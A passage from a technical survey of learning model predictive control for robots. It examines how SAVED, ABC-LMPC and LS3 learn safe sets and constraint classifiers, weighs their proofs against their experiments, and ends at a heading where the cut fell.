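The result requires every run to have the same start, constraints and cost function. The dynamics must be continuous and exactly known, with no disturbances, and the cost must be continuous and positive everywhere except at the target. The planner must also solve its problem exactly or return a plan no worse than the shifted one.

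A cost that never rises can still settle at a mediocre value. For strictly convex problems, Rosolia and Borrelli also prove that if the runs converge to a fixed trajectory that meets some technical conditions, replacing a finite stretch of it cannot lower the cost. For other problems, they expect only a local version of this result.

In one Learning MPC simulation, a car must drive around an elliptical obstacle and stop at a target 54 units away. The first run takes 39 steps. The next four take 21, 18, 17 and 16, and then the controller stops improving. A separate solver, started from the final trajectory, also finds nothing better nearby. In another simulation, a linear system with a four-step horizon, the cost falls from 57.2 to 49.9 after a single run, and the final trajectory matches the known optimum to within 0.00002 at every step.

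The set takes a lot of computation to search because it consists of isolated points, so planning becomes a mixed-integer program even for linear systems. The proof also assumes a system without noise, and Rosolia and Borrelli write that with disturbances "all the guarantees are lost", as for any MPC scheme designed for deterministic systems.

### SAVED: the same idea with learned dynamics

Rosolia and Borrelli then joined a group that applied the idea to robots whose dynamics are noisy, nonlinear and unknown in advance. In *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019) replace every exact ingredient of Learning MPC with an estimate except the constraint test, a function that checks whether a state breaks a constraint. The user still supplies this test, along with a goal set and a number of slow but successful demonstrations.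 Each step has a cost of 1 outside the goal set and 0 inside it, so nobody has to design a detailed cost function.

SAVED learns the dynamics with a five-network ensemble like that of Chua and colleagues, and it uses a single network throughout each simulated rollout.

A second ensemble of five networks estimates the number of steps left to the goal. The planner needs this estimate because most plans are too short to reach the goal and would otherwise all have the same cost. The networks learn first from the demonstrations and then from the robot's own attempts. This value function replaces Q, but unlike Q, which listed costs recorded in actual runs, it also gives estimates for states that no run has visited.

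The safe set also needs a looser definition, since a noisy robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. SAVED accepts every state within a distance α of a state recorded in a successful run. This is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier whose only setting is α. Thananjeyan and colleagues consider it reasonable because their states consist of fewer than 17 numbers. The later *LS3* uses a neural network instead. As the robot improves, it may lose the ability to finish the task from states it visited long ago. SAVED can therefore drop old states from the set, although keeping all of them worked well in the experiments.

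The planner uses CEM and simulates each candidate action sequence several times. It discards a sequence if any rollout ends outside the safe set, or if more than a fraction 1 − β of the rollouts break a constraint at any step. For example, β = 0.8 allows up to 20% of the rollouts to break a constraint, and β = 1 allows none.

This is a chance constraint on one plan, so it does not limit the risk over the whole task. β also determines how much one network's predictions count when the other networks disagree. If the rollouts are split evenly among the five networks, a plan can pass at β = 0.8 even when every rollout from one network ends in a collision, and that network may be the only one that is right. At β = 1, the rollouts from any one network can be enough to reject the plan.

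### The proof with approximate parts

Every step of the feasibility proof fails when the model is learned and the safe set is approximate. The proof's induction starts from an old action sequence that was certain to work again. In SAVED, the start state varies slightly and noise acts on the robot, so repeating the old actions produces a different path. The new path may well be close to the old one, but the proof requires them to be identical.

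After the first action, the robot is not at x(1). The rollouts predict a spread of states, and if the networks share an error, the true state may lie outside that spread. In that case, the rest of the plan has not been checked from the robot's actual state. Even with a perfect model, the same plan can pass the check at one step and fail at the next, with the robot's situation unchanged, because the rollouts are random. A plan with a 1% risk of violation under the model passes a 20-rollout test at β = 1 with probability 0.99^20, or 82%.

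Appending the old action v is no longer possible either. The rollouts end in many different states, close to different recorded ones, so no single recorded action fits them all. Even for a single end state, the recorded action may not work, because the end state is usually only near a recorded one. Suppose the car from the background section, which brakes at 5 m/s², was 4 m from the wall at 6 m/s during a successful run. Stopping from that speed takes 3.6 m. With α = 1, measured in metres and metres per second together, the safe set also includes a car 3.5 m from the wall at 6.5 m/s, which needs 4.2 m to stop. Even with the recorded action, full braking, this car hits the wall at 2.7 m/s.

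For this recorded state, α = 0.25 would be small enough to exclude every false acceptance. A run that passed the same point with less room to spare would need a smaller α. The controller learns to finish faster, so its later runs may well leave less room, but α stays fixed.

The enlarged set, which allows all states within α of a recorded one, is still invariant if Lα + 2w ≤ α. Here L is the most that applying the recorded action from two nearby states can multiply the distance between them, and w is the most that a disturbance can shift the next state. A state within α of a recorded one then moves to within Lα + 2w of the next recorded one, with a factor of 2 because a disturbance also acted on the recorded run. With L = 0.8 and α = 1, for example, the set stays invariant under disturbances of up to 0.1. The car does not meet this condition, because a car that is closer to the wall and faster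 than the recorded one gets further ahead of it at every step.

Noise also weakens the evidence from a recorded success. It shows only that success from that state is possible, whereas under deterministic dynamics it shows that the same actions will always succeed from there. If the robot succeeds from some region 20% of the time and passes through it in ten runs, the region has an 89% chance of entering the safe set, because one success is enough to add it and failed runs do not remove it.

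The result on cost no longer holds, for similar reasons. The learned value function may predict a lower cost than the robot can achieve, and CEM may not find the best plan. Thananjeyan and colleagues claim neither result for SAVED and leave guarantees on safety and convergence to future work.

### The simulated benchmarks

The case for SAVED is therefore experimental. In four of its six simulated tasks, a point moves through a plane, with drag and noise, toward a goal of radius 1. In the first, the point has a long way to travel but no obstacles. In the other three, an obstacle blocks the direct path, leaves only a small channel, or surrounds the goal except for one entrance. All three obstacle tasks use β = 1.

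Thananjeyan and colleagues compared SAVED with the following methods, all of which received the same demonstrations:

- behaviour cloning, which imitates the demonstrations;
- the planner of Chua and colleagues without a safe set or value function, once with the simple cost and once with a hand-designed one;
- two model-free algorithms, SACfD and OEFD, which learn actions directly and pay a penalty of 100 for a violation;
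- SAVED without its safe set.

The planners without a safe set used the same rule for discarding risky sequences. Each method ran three times per task.

SAVED never broke a constraint in the navigation tasks. It also succeeded more often in its first 100 attempts than the model-free algorithms did in 10,000. Only behaviour cloning and the planner with the hand-designed cost ever had a higher success rate, and cloning did not improve on the demonstrations.

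The record of no violations is not very distinctive, because the model-free algorithms and the planner with the simple cost also mostly respected the constraints in the first 100 attempts. They made almost no progress toward the goal, so they had few chances to hit an obstacle. Three repetitions of 100 attempts also give only 300 clean attempts per task. Treating these as draws from a single distribution, although the controller changed between attempts, gives an upper bound of about 1% on the violation rate with 95% confidence.

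Without the safe set, SAVED succeeded much less often, especially around obstacles. This shows that ending each plan near a past success helps the robot finish the task, but it does not show how many collisions the safe set prevented.

The other two tasks, reaching with a simulated arm and moving a block, have no constraints, so they test only how fast SAVED learns. It learned faster than every other method, but on the block task the model-free algorithms reached a better final result after 10,000 attempts. The safe set made no difference on the reaching task, which Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect was too easy. The setting α = 15 may also have contributed, since the state consists of joint angles, joint speeds and a goal position, and a distance that large probably excludes very little.

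### Tying a knot with a surgical robot

The da Vinci is a surgical robot with cable-driven arms, which are hard to control precisely. In the main physical experiment, one arm wrapped a thread around the other, which then grasped the loose end and pulled it through. SAVED controlled only the wrapping motion, and a fixed program moved the other arm. The constraint required the learned path to stay inside a 1 cm tube around the demonstrations. Thananjeyan and colleagues programmed 100 demonstrations averaging about 34 steps, and used a horizon of 10 and β = 0.8.

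Over 50 training attempts, which took about an hour, SAVED succeeded more than 75% of the time, while the two baselines succeeded less than 5% of the time. Any attempt that broke the constraint counted as a failure, so SAVED broke it in fewer than a quarter of its attempts, which the paper describes as occasional violations. SACfD left the tube almost every time. The planner without a safe set rarely left the tube but almost never finished the knot. It ran with β = 1, a stricter limit than SAVED's, so its violation rate is not directly comparable to SAVED's.

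After training, the robot tied the knot in all 20 trials, averaging 21.9 steps, which is clearly faster than the demonstrations. With only 20 trials, though, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

A second task on the same robot, tracing a figure eight, showed a limitation of safe sets built from states. The path crosses itself in the middle, and SAVED learned to turn off at the crossing and skip part of the figure. Every state on the shortcut was close to a state from a successful run, and the safe set does not record the order in which the robot should visit them. Thananjeyan and colleagues had to split the path into two segments and train on each separately. SAVED then succeeded in over 80% of attempts on both segments.

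The planner without a safe set broke the constraint on nearly every attempt at the figure eight, even though it discarded risky sequences by the same rule, again with β = 1. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the planner's longer horizon, 30 steps instead of 10, made CEM unlikely to sample any sequence that stayed inside the narrow tube. If so, a safety test on candidate plans protects the robot only when the search finds candidates that pass.

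### What α and β change

Thananjeyan and colleagues varied both settings in the navigation task with the blocking obstacle. When α was too small, the robot hardly explored. It collected little data near the goal, so its model was poor there, and it often could not find a plan that ended near a recorded state further along the path. When α was too large, the robot entered unsafe regions early in training.

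These are the effects of false rejection and false acceptance, and no formula gives the right α between the two extremes. The navigation tasks used α = 3, three times the radius of the goal, and the surgical tasks used 0.05. The researchers tuned α for each task by seeing what worked, which requires running trials with a badly set controller.

Lowering β let the robot take more risks and produced many more collisions. At β = 0, the planner ignored the obstacle, and most attempts ended in a collision or another failure. But on the physical robot, the researchers found some risk useful because the 1 cm tube left little room to explore.

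### How much of the guarantee can be recovered

SAVED differs from Learning MPC in having both noisy dynamics and a learned model. A follow-up, *ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), addresses only the noise. It assumes that the nonlinear dynamics are known exactly and that random disturbances stay within known bounds.

They repair the proof by changing what the safe set contains. It now contains every state the machine could have visited under the earlier controller, whatever the disturbances, instead of only the states it did visit. The planner also chooses feedback rules instead of fixed actions, so the response can depend on where the machine ends up. The final step of the shifted plan is then the earlier controller, which keeps the machine inside the set for every possible disturbance. With these changes, a permitted plan always exists, the machine reaches the goal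 with a probability that approaches 1, and the expected cost does not rise from run to run. The proof also requires a goal set in which the machine can stay despite the disturbances, and a first controller that never breaks a constraint.

Nobody can compute the set of all reachable states for a general nonlinear system, so the implementation returns to samples. It runs the controller five times per round, records the states and again accepts everything within α of them. Thananjeyan and colleagues state that this sampled version is not invariant under disturbances and becomes more accurate with more runs. The implementation also goes back to fixed action sequences and replaces the constraints with penalties of 100 million for each forbidden state and 1 million for ending outside the safe set. When no sequence satisfies both requirements, the search therefore violates the safe-set requirement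 first, even though that requirement was meant to protect future steps.

The experiments still went well. In a simulated navigation task, the average cost fell from 42.6 to about 20, and for a seven-joint arm it fell from 37.8 to about 18, with no violations in either. However, the disturbances were small. In the navigation task, they were at most 0.05 in each coordinate at each step, and α was 2.

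*ABC-LMPC* also extends the range of starting states. The robot makes a short excursion from a recorded state, and if all five simulated excursions return to the safe set, the next run may start from a point along the way. After five returns, the chance that the next excursion fails could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The procedure also tries candidates until one passes, which makes it more likely that one passes by luck. In the navigation task, ABC-LMPC moved the start from 25 to 70 units away from the goal within 20 rounds, without a violation.

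For linear systems, the controller can fill the gaps between recorded states without losing the proof. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019), also by Rosolia and Borrelli, uses the convex hull of the earlier safe sets, which contains every weighted average of their states. If a state is such an average, the controller can apply the same average of the old actions. Because the system is linear, the next state is then the same average of the old next states, so it is also in the hull. The argument still holds under bounded disturbances if the original sets are invariant under them. It fails when there is an obstacle in the way, because the average of a path to the left and a path to the right may run through the obstacle. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) applies the linear method with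 a horizon of only three steps. Over four runs, the safe set grew and the cost fell until it levelled off.

Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli (2025), in *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems*, also return to a learned model. They know the form of the equations but have only upper and lower bounds for some constants, such as the stiffness of a spring. New measurements narrow these bounds. The controller computes a tube around each predicted path. The tube contains every state the system could reach with any constants within the bounds and any allowed disturbance. The safe set stores tubes instead of single states, and a plan passes if its final tube fits inside a stored tube or an average of stored tubes.

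A fixed feedback rule pulls the system toward the predicted path, so deviations shrink at each step. The set of states within α of a past success did not meet this condition. Petrenz and colleagues prove that their learned set is invariant, that a permitted plan always exists and that the system never breaks a constraint. The proof depends on correct bounds and linear dynamics.

They tested the controller on a simulated mass with a spring and a damper. An existing method with a fixed terminal set needed a horizon of at least 22 steps to find any permitted plan. With 25 steps, its cost was 159 and its average computation time was 11.9 seconds. The learned set allowed a horizon of 12 steps, which reduced the cost to 140 and the computation time to 3.6 seconds. The best possible cost with the true constants known was 135. With a horizon of 6 steps, the learned controller still found permitted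 plans, but its cost rose to 161.

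## LS3: two safety classifiers learned from camera images

SAVED accepts a state if it lies close enough to one recorded in a successful run. That works when a state consists of a dozen or so positions and speeds, but a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and the distance between two images is a poor measure of how similar the states are. A moving shadow can change thousands of pixels, while a cable touching an obstacle may change only a few. LS3 (Latent Space Safe Sets) keeps SAVED's rule that every plan must end near a state from a successful run. Wilcox and colleagues compress each image into a latent state, then train a neural network to recognize which latent states belong to the safe set. They also have to learn the constraint test, which was the only part of SAVED that was exact.

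### What the system learns

LS3 has six learned parts.

| Part | What it estimates | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | the latent state of an image, 32 numbers | images recorded in advance |
| Dynamics model | the next latent state after an action | all recorded steps |
| Constraint classifier | the probability that a state breaks a constraint | violating states against all others |
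| Safe-set classifier | whether a state resembles those on successful runs | successful runs against all others |
| Goal classifier | whether the task is complete | final states of successful runs against other states |
| Value function | the reward still to come | demonstrations and the robot's own runs |

The encoder is half of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image and the other rebuilds it. Training rewards a pixel-by-pixel match with the original, with a very small extra term that keeps the latent states near a standard bell curve. This objective does not include safety. If contact between a cable and an obstacle shows up in only four of 4,096 pixels, leaving it out of the latent state barely increases the training loss. A safe image and an unsafe one may then get nearly the same latent state, and a classifier given only latent states cannot separate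 them.

LS3 trains the encoder only on the data recorded in advance. Once the robot starts to work, LS3 retrains the other five parts after every ten runs in simulation, or every five on the physical robot.

The dynamics model is an ensemble of networks like that of Chua and colleagues. LS3 picks a network separately at each step of a simulated rollout, whereas SAVED keeps one network for the whole rollout. This matters when only one network correctly predicts a danger that takes several steps to develop. With an ensemble of five, SAVED uses that network in a fifth of its rollouts, while LS3 uses it for three steps in a row in only one rollout out of 125.

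The constraint classifier needs training data that includes constraint violations. For a simulated navigation task, Wilcox and colleagues recorded 50 runs in which the robot starts at a random position, moves randomly for 15 steps and then heads straight for the obstacle. They suggest that on other tasks such data could come from earlier controllers or from runs under human supervision. The classifier trains on encodings of real images, but the planner applies it to latent states predicted by the dynamics model. These states may not correspond to any image the camera could take, so a low error rate on real images does not imply a low error rate on them.

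### Successes, failures and the recursive target

The safe set of LS3 contains the states from which the robot has completed the task. If a classifier for this set were trained with every state on a successful run labeled 1 and every other state labeled 0, enough failed runs would make it reject the starting area. All runs start from nearly the same place, so when the robot makes a mistake 80 steps into a run, the 80 states before the mistake also get the label 0, including states from which it has succeeded many times.

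To correct this bias, Wilcox and colleagues train the classifier f towards a recursive target:

```
target for s(t) = max( 1_S(s(t)), γ f(s(t+1)) )
```

The indicator 1_S(s(t)) is 1 if s(t) lies on a successful run and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. A state on a failed run now gets credit if the next state looks safe, because a robot that can step from s(t) to s(t+1) and finish the task from there can also finish it from s(t).

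A small calculation gives the size of the correction. Suppose that a share q of the runs through some region succeed, and that in the failed runs the next state scores as high as the present one. The network settles at the average of its targets, so f = q + (1 − q)γf, which gives

f = q / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

If half of the runs succeed, plain labels give a score of 0.5. The score rises to 0.59 with γ = 0.3, which Wilcox and colleagues use for navigation and a simulated arm, and to 0.91 with γ = 0.9, which they use for pushing blocks and routing a cable.

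The score is therefore not a probability of success. LS3 usually starts with a threshold of 0.8. Under the same assumptions, a region reaches this threshold at a success rate of 74% if γ = 0.3, but at only 29% if γ = 0.9. Accepting a region with such a low success rate is harmless if the failures came from poor control later in the run. If the region itself is dangerous, the recursion causes a false acceptance instead of preventing a false rejection. The formula does not distinguish between these cases. Because γ is below 1, the score of a region from which no run has ever succeeded still falls towards zero, unless the region leads into a better one.

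The definition also equates safety with success, so if a robot waits in a corner until time runs out, its states count as failures even though it has broken no constraint. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) also treats constraints as classification in a latent space, but derives its unsafe set from reachability analysis instead of a record of successes.

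### The planning problem

At each step, LS3 looks for the best solution to this problem:

```
choose      a(0), …, a(H−1)
to maximize E[ Σ f_G(z(k)) + V(z(H)) ]     sum over k = 1, …, H−1
subject to  z(0) ~ f_enc(image)
            z(k+1) ~ f_dyn(z(k), a(k))     k = 0, …, H−1
            P̂[ z(H) ∈ S ] ≥ 1 − δ_S
            P̂[ z(k) ∈ C ] ≤ δ_C            k = 0, …, H−1
where       S = { z : f_S(z) ≥ δ_S }
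```

Here z is a latent state, f_G the goal classifier, V the value function and f_S the safe-set classifier. C is the set of latent states whose images show a constraint violation, and the constraint classifier approximates this set. The hat on P marks a probability that the planner estimates from simulated rollouts. As in SAVED, V guides the search when plans are too short to reach the goal.

As written, the constraint test includes the current state, which no action can change, but omits the last predicted state, which only the safe-set classifier checks. This would be enough in the general template, where the safe set lies inside the allowed set, but two separately trained networks may disagree. If the safe-set classifier wrongly accepts a final state on the far side of an obstacle's edge, the constraint classifier cannot reject it because it is not applied to that state.

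The symbol δ_S stands for both the score a state needs to belong to the safe set S and, in the chance constraint, the share of rollouts that may miss S. At δ_S = 0.8, a state needs a score of 0.8, but only 20% of the rollouts, 4 out of 20, have to end in S. Lowering δ_S to 0.64 makes it easier for a state to qualify but raises the required number of rollouts to 8, so it is not sensible to use one value for both. The supplement describes δ_S as a setting of the classifier, which is the more natural reading, but its list of settings gives no separate value for the share of rollouts.

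δ_C is overloaded too. Besides limiting both the risk of the whole task and the risk of each predicted state, it appears in the sensitivity experiments as the threshold that decides whether a predicted state counts as violating. Outside those experiments, Wilcox and colleagues set it to 0.2 on all four tasks.

### From an image to the first action

In the navigation task, a point has to travel 120 units to a goal on the other side of a large obstacle. Every movement includes a little random noise. The demonstrations take a wide detour, going 20 steps north and 40 steps east before turning towards the goal. LS3 plans five steps ahead. Suppose the point is close to the obstacle. LS3 encodes the current image and starts its CEM search with 1,000 action sequences, drawn uniformly from all actions the point can take. Any trajectory that fails a safety test gets a large penalty.

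Three invented candidates illustrate the choice. To keep the example simple, all 20 rollouts of a plan end with the same safe-set score.

| Plan | Estimated steps to the goal | Rollouts in the obstacle, at the worst step | Safe-set score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 40 | 11 of 20 | 0.10 |
| Close around the corner | 50 | 3 of 20 | 0.70 |
| Wide detour, as demonstrated | 65 | 0 of 20 | 0.93 |

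The plan straight ahead fails both tests. The plan around the corner passes the constraint test, which allows up to 4 of 20 rollouts to violate the constraint, but it fails the other test because its final score is below 0.8. Only the detour passes both, so later rounds concentrate on sequences like it. The point then executes the first action of the resulting plan, one step north.

At each step, the robot must find a plan that returns to the safe set a few steps later, but it never has to complete that return. It can therefore stay outside the set for a long time. With an exact model this would be safe, because the return would remain possible. With a learned model, the return is only predicted anew at each step, and an error may become apparent only when the robot tries to go back.

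### A safe-set threshold that falls until a plan passes

The outcome of the example depends on whether the first 1,000 random sequences include the detour. If no plan in a round passes the safe-set test, LS3 multiplies δ_S by 0.8 and restarts the search. Without a detour among the candidates, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.64, and the plan around the corner passes with its score of 0.70. Even if the restarted search samples the detour, the planner prefers the corner plan because it is 15 steps shorter.

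Whether LS3 accepts a plan therefore depends on the other plans in the batch. LS3 also cannot distinguish a situation with no safe plan from one where the search missed a safe plan, and it relaxes the test in both cases.

The procedure sets no floor on the threshold, so it cannot guarantee a fixed level of safety. Repeated reductions lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.64, 0.51, 0.41, 0.33 and so on. If the best available plan ends at a score m below 0.8, the search stops at a threshold between 0.8m and m, and the planner chooses the most rewarding plan that scores at least that much. In difficult situations, the terminal test therefore only requires a score close to the best one found. For example, if the best plan scores 0.1, plans that score 0.09 can pass.

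LS3 formally always has a permitted plan at the next step, because it lowers the threshold for permitting plans until one qualifies. Classical recursive feasibility is valuable because the set stays fixed throughout the proof. To state a probability for LS3, a designer would need the lowest threshold used during the task, which nobody knows in advance. Even then, the number would be a classifier score, which the recursive target inflates.

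Wilcox and colleagues write that LS3 keeps the guarantees of SAVED and ABC-LMPC under the same additional assumptions. Thananjeyan and colleagues proved no guarantees for SAVED, and their proof for ABC-LMPC requires exactly known dynamics and a safe set that contains every state the earlier controller could have reached. LS3 satisfies neither condition, so the guarantee applies only to an idealized version of the program, not the one they ran.

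The threshold δ_C does not adapt in this way. If every candidate fails the constraint test, they all receive the penalty, and the search still returns an action. LS3 has no backup controller that could stop the robot instead.

### Three simulated tasks

Wilcox and colleagues tested LS3 on the navigation task and two harder ones. In the reaching task, a simulated arm with two joints must bring its tip to a target without entering a forbidden zone. A single image doesn't show how fast the arm is moving, so LS3 receives several consecutive images at once. In sequential pushing, a robot pushes three blocks forward across a table, one after another, and breaks the constraint if a block falls off. An episode lasts 100 steps in the navigation and reaching tasks and 150 in sequential pushing.

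Harder tasks use more prerecorded data. Navigation and reaching each use 50 demonstrations and 50 runs with violations, and reaching also uses 100 short random runs. Pushing uses 500 demonstrations and 300 runs with random behaviour or violations.

The following rates cover all episodes during training. They are averages over 10 random seeds, with standard errors.

| Task | Success, LS3 | Success without the safe set | Violations, LS3 | Violations without the safe set |
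|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8% ± 0.4 | 81.8% ± 1.9 | 0.5% ± 0.1 | 1.9% ± 0.6 |
| Reaching | 87.0% ± 2.4 | 73.6% ± 2.5 | 10.2% ± 2.7 | 24.7% ± 2.7 |
| Sequential pushing | 64.8% ± 4.9 | 36.6% ± 3.0 | 10.7% ± 1.6 | 12.2% ± 3.1 |

The safe set raises success on every task, and by a wide margin in pushing. Its effect on violations is less consistent. In reaching, it cuts them by more than half, a difference nearly four times its standard error. In navigation, the difference is a little over twice its standard error. In pushing, the difference is 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.5, so there is no evidence of an effect. Without the safe set, at least half of the pushing episodes ended with neither a success nor a violation, so the robot mostly ran out of time. The terminal test therefore seems to help the robot finish the pushing task more than it prevents violations.

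The recursive target also matters most in pushing. With plain labels instead, LS3 did about as well in navigation, learned more slowly in reaching and performed much worse in pushing, where γ is 0.9 and the recursion has the most influence.

### Why a less capable robot can look safer

Two of the baselines violated the pushing constraint less often than LS3. SACfD, which imitates the demonstrations and then learns actions directly, violated it in 3.3% of episodes and succeeded in 42.5%. A variant with a learned recovery policy, which takes over when a violation seems likely, violated it in 5.4% and succeeded in 46.6%. Wilcox and colleagues attribute the lower violation rates to the baselines spending less time than LS3 where violations can happen, since a robot that rarely gets a block moving has few chances to push one off the table.

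Exposure is surely part of the explanation, but the published rates suggest that it isn't all of it. In pushing, SACfD had about 8 violations for every 100 successes, the variant with a recovery policy had 12, and LS3 had 17. If violations rose in proportion to completed tasks, these figures would be equal. A third baseline, AWAC, which first learns from recorded data and then continues online, succeeded in only 0.6% of pushing episodes but still violated the constraint in 13.8%, so a low success rate doesn't by itself prevent violations. Violations per step spent near the edge of the table would be a fairer comparison than either rate.

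In the reaching task, LS3 broke the constraint in 10.2% of episodes, compared with 14.6% for SACfD and 14.2% for the variant with a recovery policy. LS3 also succeeded more often than the other two methods, which each succeeded only about half the time.

The 10.7% violation rate for pushing is not directly comparable to the limit δ_C = 0.2, so it doesn't show that LS3 met its limit with room to spare. The planner applies the 20% limit to each predicted state, as estimated by its own model and classifier, whereas 10.7% is the share of real episodes with a violation at any of up to 150 steps. At a 20% risk per executed step, more than half of all episodes would contain a violation within four steps. An episode rate of 10.7% over 150 steps corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.075% per step, less than 1/250 of the limit. Something other than the limit kept the actual risk this low. Most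 of the movement probably takes place far from the edge, and the penalized search probably tends to settle on plans well inside the limit.

The 20% also appears in the original objective, as a limit on the risk of the whole task. LS3 stayed below it on all three tasks, but so did SACfD, which had no such limit and was only penalized for violations. Wilcox and colleagues tried five penalty sizes for SACfD and found that larger ones hurt task performance without making violations much rarer. The rates are averages over all of training, including the clumsy early episodes, so they don't estimate the risk in later use.

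### Routing a real cable

In the physical experiment, a da Vinci surgical robot holds one end of a red cable and has to guide it to a green target without letting the cable or its own arm touch a blue obstacle. The planner has to predict how the rest of the cable will trail behind the gripper, which is hard to describe in equations. Wilcox and colleagues recorded 420 demonstrations, which are safe but slow because they keep well clear of the obstacle. They added 150 runs that follow a demonstration for a while and then continue with random actions. Each attempt lasts at most 50 steps.

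LS3 soon became faster than the demonstrations, while SACfD and its variant with a recovery policy failed to learn the task and broke the constraint more often than LS3. Exposure can't explain this difference, since the robots that made the least progress had the most violations. The result is therefore better evidence for the method than the pushing results are, but it comes from only three repetitions, which is very few for comparing the rates of uncommon events.

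Software also made the classifiers' task easier by separating the cable from everything else in the images that all the methods received. If those images show only the cable, the constraint classifier must have learned the obstacle's position from examples, and it would not detect a change in that position.

### Horizon and thresholds

Wilcox and colleagues varied three settings in the pushing task, with 10 seeds for each value. A lower δ_C generally led to fewer violations, and removing the constraint classifier's test led to more. The safe-set classifier had no measurable effect on violations in this task.

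The safe-set threshold, δ_S, had a less simple effect. After training on recorded data alone, the robot completed the task only if δ_S was high enough to keep it near past successes. Higher values did better overall, but performance suffered when the threshold was too high. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to the planner exploiting local maxima of the safe-set classifier. A high threshold leaves only the peaks of the classifier's score, and some of those peaks are errors. A search over thousands of plans will find them, just as the search in the warehouse example finds the shortcuts that its classifier misses. Raising the threshold therefore doesn't always make the robot safer, because it can concentrate the search on the states where the classifier is most overconfident.

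The best horizon was three steps. With a horizon of one, the robot learned quickly and then stopped improving, because the next state has to lie in the safe set and the robot can hardly leave the paths it already knows. With a horizon of three, two states of each plan may lie outside the set, which leaves room for shortcuts. Longer horizons made the robot unreliable, because prediction errors accumulate and plans stray further from past successes before they return. A longer horizon makes a car with exact dynamics safer, but a learned model's errors keep the horizon short, so the terminal test has to compensate.

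### How much data the classifiers need

LS3 learns its safe set from demonstrations, so its behaviour depends on how many it receives. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) ran the same kind of planner with different amounts of recorded data. They kept LS3's main settings for navigation, including a safe-set threshold of 0.8, a constraint threshold of 0.2, a horizon of five and 20 rollouts per plan. In all three of their tasks, the planner steers a simulated point to a goal using 64-by-64-pixel images.

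In the first task, the robot steers around a block by choosing its velocity, and it never earned reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. In the second, it passes through a narrow channel between two chambers, and it needed at least 50 demonstrations. In the third, it steers around a block again but controls its acceleration, and no number of demonstrations produced a reliable controller. The robot almost always either learned the task or failed completely.

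Quessy and colleagues trace the failures to the safe set. With few demonstrations, the first controller is poor and often misses the goal. Its failed runs enter the training data, so the value function and the safe set shrink. The next controller then explores less and fails again. In the first task, the safe set had almost disappeared after 50 updates, and the robot stayed where it started.

The formula for the recursive target plausibly explains why the number of demonstrations matters. If 25 successful demonstrations and 50 later failures all pass through the starting area, a third of the runs succeed, and the area scores 0.42 with γ = 0.3, the value used in this study. With 125 demonstrations and the same 50 failures, it scores 0.78, almost at the threshold. The recursion reduces the bias against failed runs but cannot outweigh a large number of them. Lowering the threshold, as LS3 does,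 wouldn't help much either. Some plan would always pass, but when every score is close to zero, the test no longer guides the robot towards the goal.

The figure of 125 demonstrations is hard to reconcile with the results of Wilcox and colleagues, whose robot succeeded in 98.8% of navigation episodes after 50 demonstrations and 50 runs with violations. The two tasks are very similar, and the scripted demonstrations follow the same pattern of 20 steps, then 40, then a turn towards the goal. Part of the gap may disappear if the 125 includes runs with violations, and differences between the two implementations may explain the rest. Either way, the minimum applies to one program on one task, so a designer can't assume it holds for another robot.

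The acceleration task probably failed because the planner saw only one image at a time, and one image doesn't show speed. When the car that brakes at 5 m/s² is 8 m from a wall, it can stop in time at 5 m/s but not at 10 m/s. A photograph would look the same in both cases, so a classifier given one image can't tell them apart, however much data it is trained on. Wilcox and colleagues avoided this problem in the reaching task by supplying several consecutive images.

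A change to the training data, which Quessy and colleagues call optimistic forgetting, made the task learnable without any extra images, so hidden speed was not the whole problem. The program reviews the robot's recent episodes 25 at a time and removes them from the training data if their return is too low. The safe set then continues to include states along the way to the goal. With this rule, the robot learned the first task from only 25 demonstrations and the acceleration task from 125.

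Forgetting failed runs carries a safety risk. Some runs fail because the robot was slow or lost, and removing them corrects a false rejection. Others may fail because the robot hit something, and removing them deletes the newest evidence of danger. The violations recorded in advance remain in the data, but they come from a script that drives into the block from random places, not from the routes the planner prefers. The robot that refused to leave its starting point was useless but safe. Quessy and colleagues report return rather than violation rates, so whether the more optimistic robot is also safe remains unknown.

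The researchers also tried to replace the scripted demonstrations with runs from a learning algorithm, which explored the first task for 4 million steps and developed four distinct behaviours. They picked 200 of its runs, half that reached the goal and half that broke the constraint. For this comparison the robot observed its position directly instead of using images. It learned more slowly from these runs than from 200 scripted ones, probably because the self-taught behaviours reached the goal but had trouble stopping there. After 50 rounds of further training, however, the self-taught runs, which were more varied, had produced a larger safe set.

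A larger safe set can result from more false acceptances as well as fewer false rejections, so its size alone is not enough to support Quessy and colleagues' expectation that it will make exploration safer. The exploration that produced the data was unrestricted, and somebody still had to specify a penalty for hitting the block and a bonus for reaching the goal. In a simulator, 4 million steps with collisions use only computing time, but collecting the data on a physical robot would cause the accidents that the classifiers are supposed to prevent.

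## Planners that learn only which states violate a constraint

LS3 trains one classifier for constraint violations and another for the safe set. The safe-set classifier is harder to train because its labels depend on what happens after a state. Some designs therefore learn only the constraint. They need another way to avoid states such as the car 8 m from the wall at full speed, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls such states irrecoverable and assumes that they lead to a violation within a fixed number of steps, whatever the robot does. A planner with a perfect model and a horizon at least that long can avoid irrecoverable states without a terminal test, because every plan from one contains a predicted violation.

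### The robust cross-entropy method

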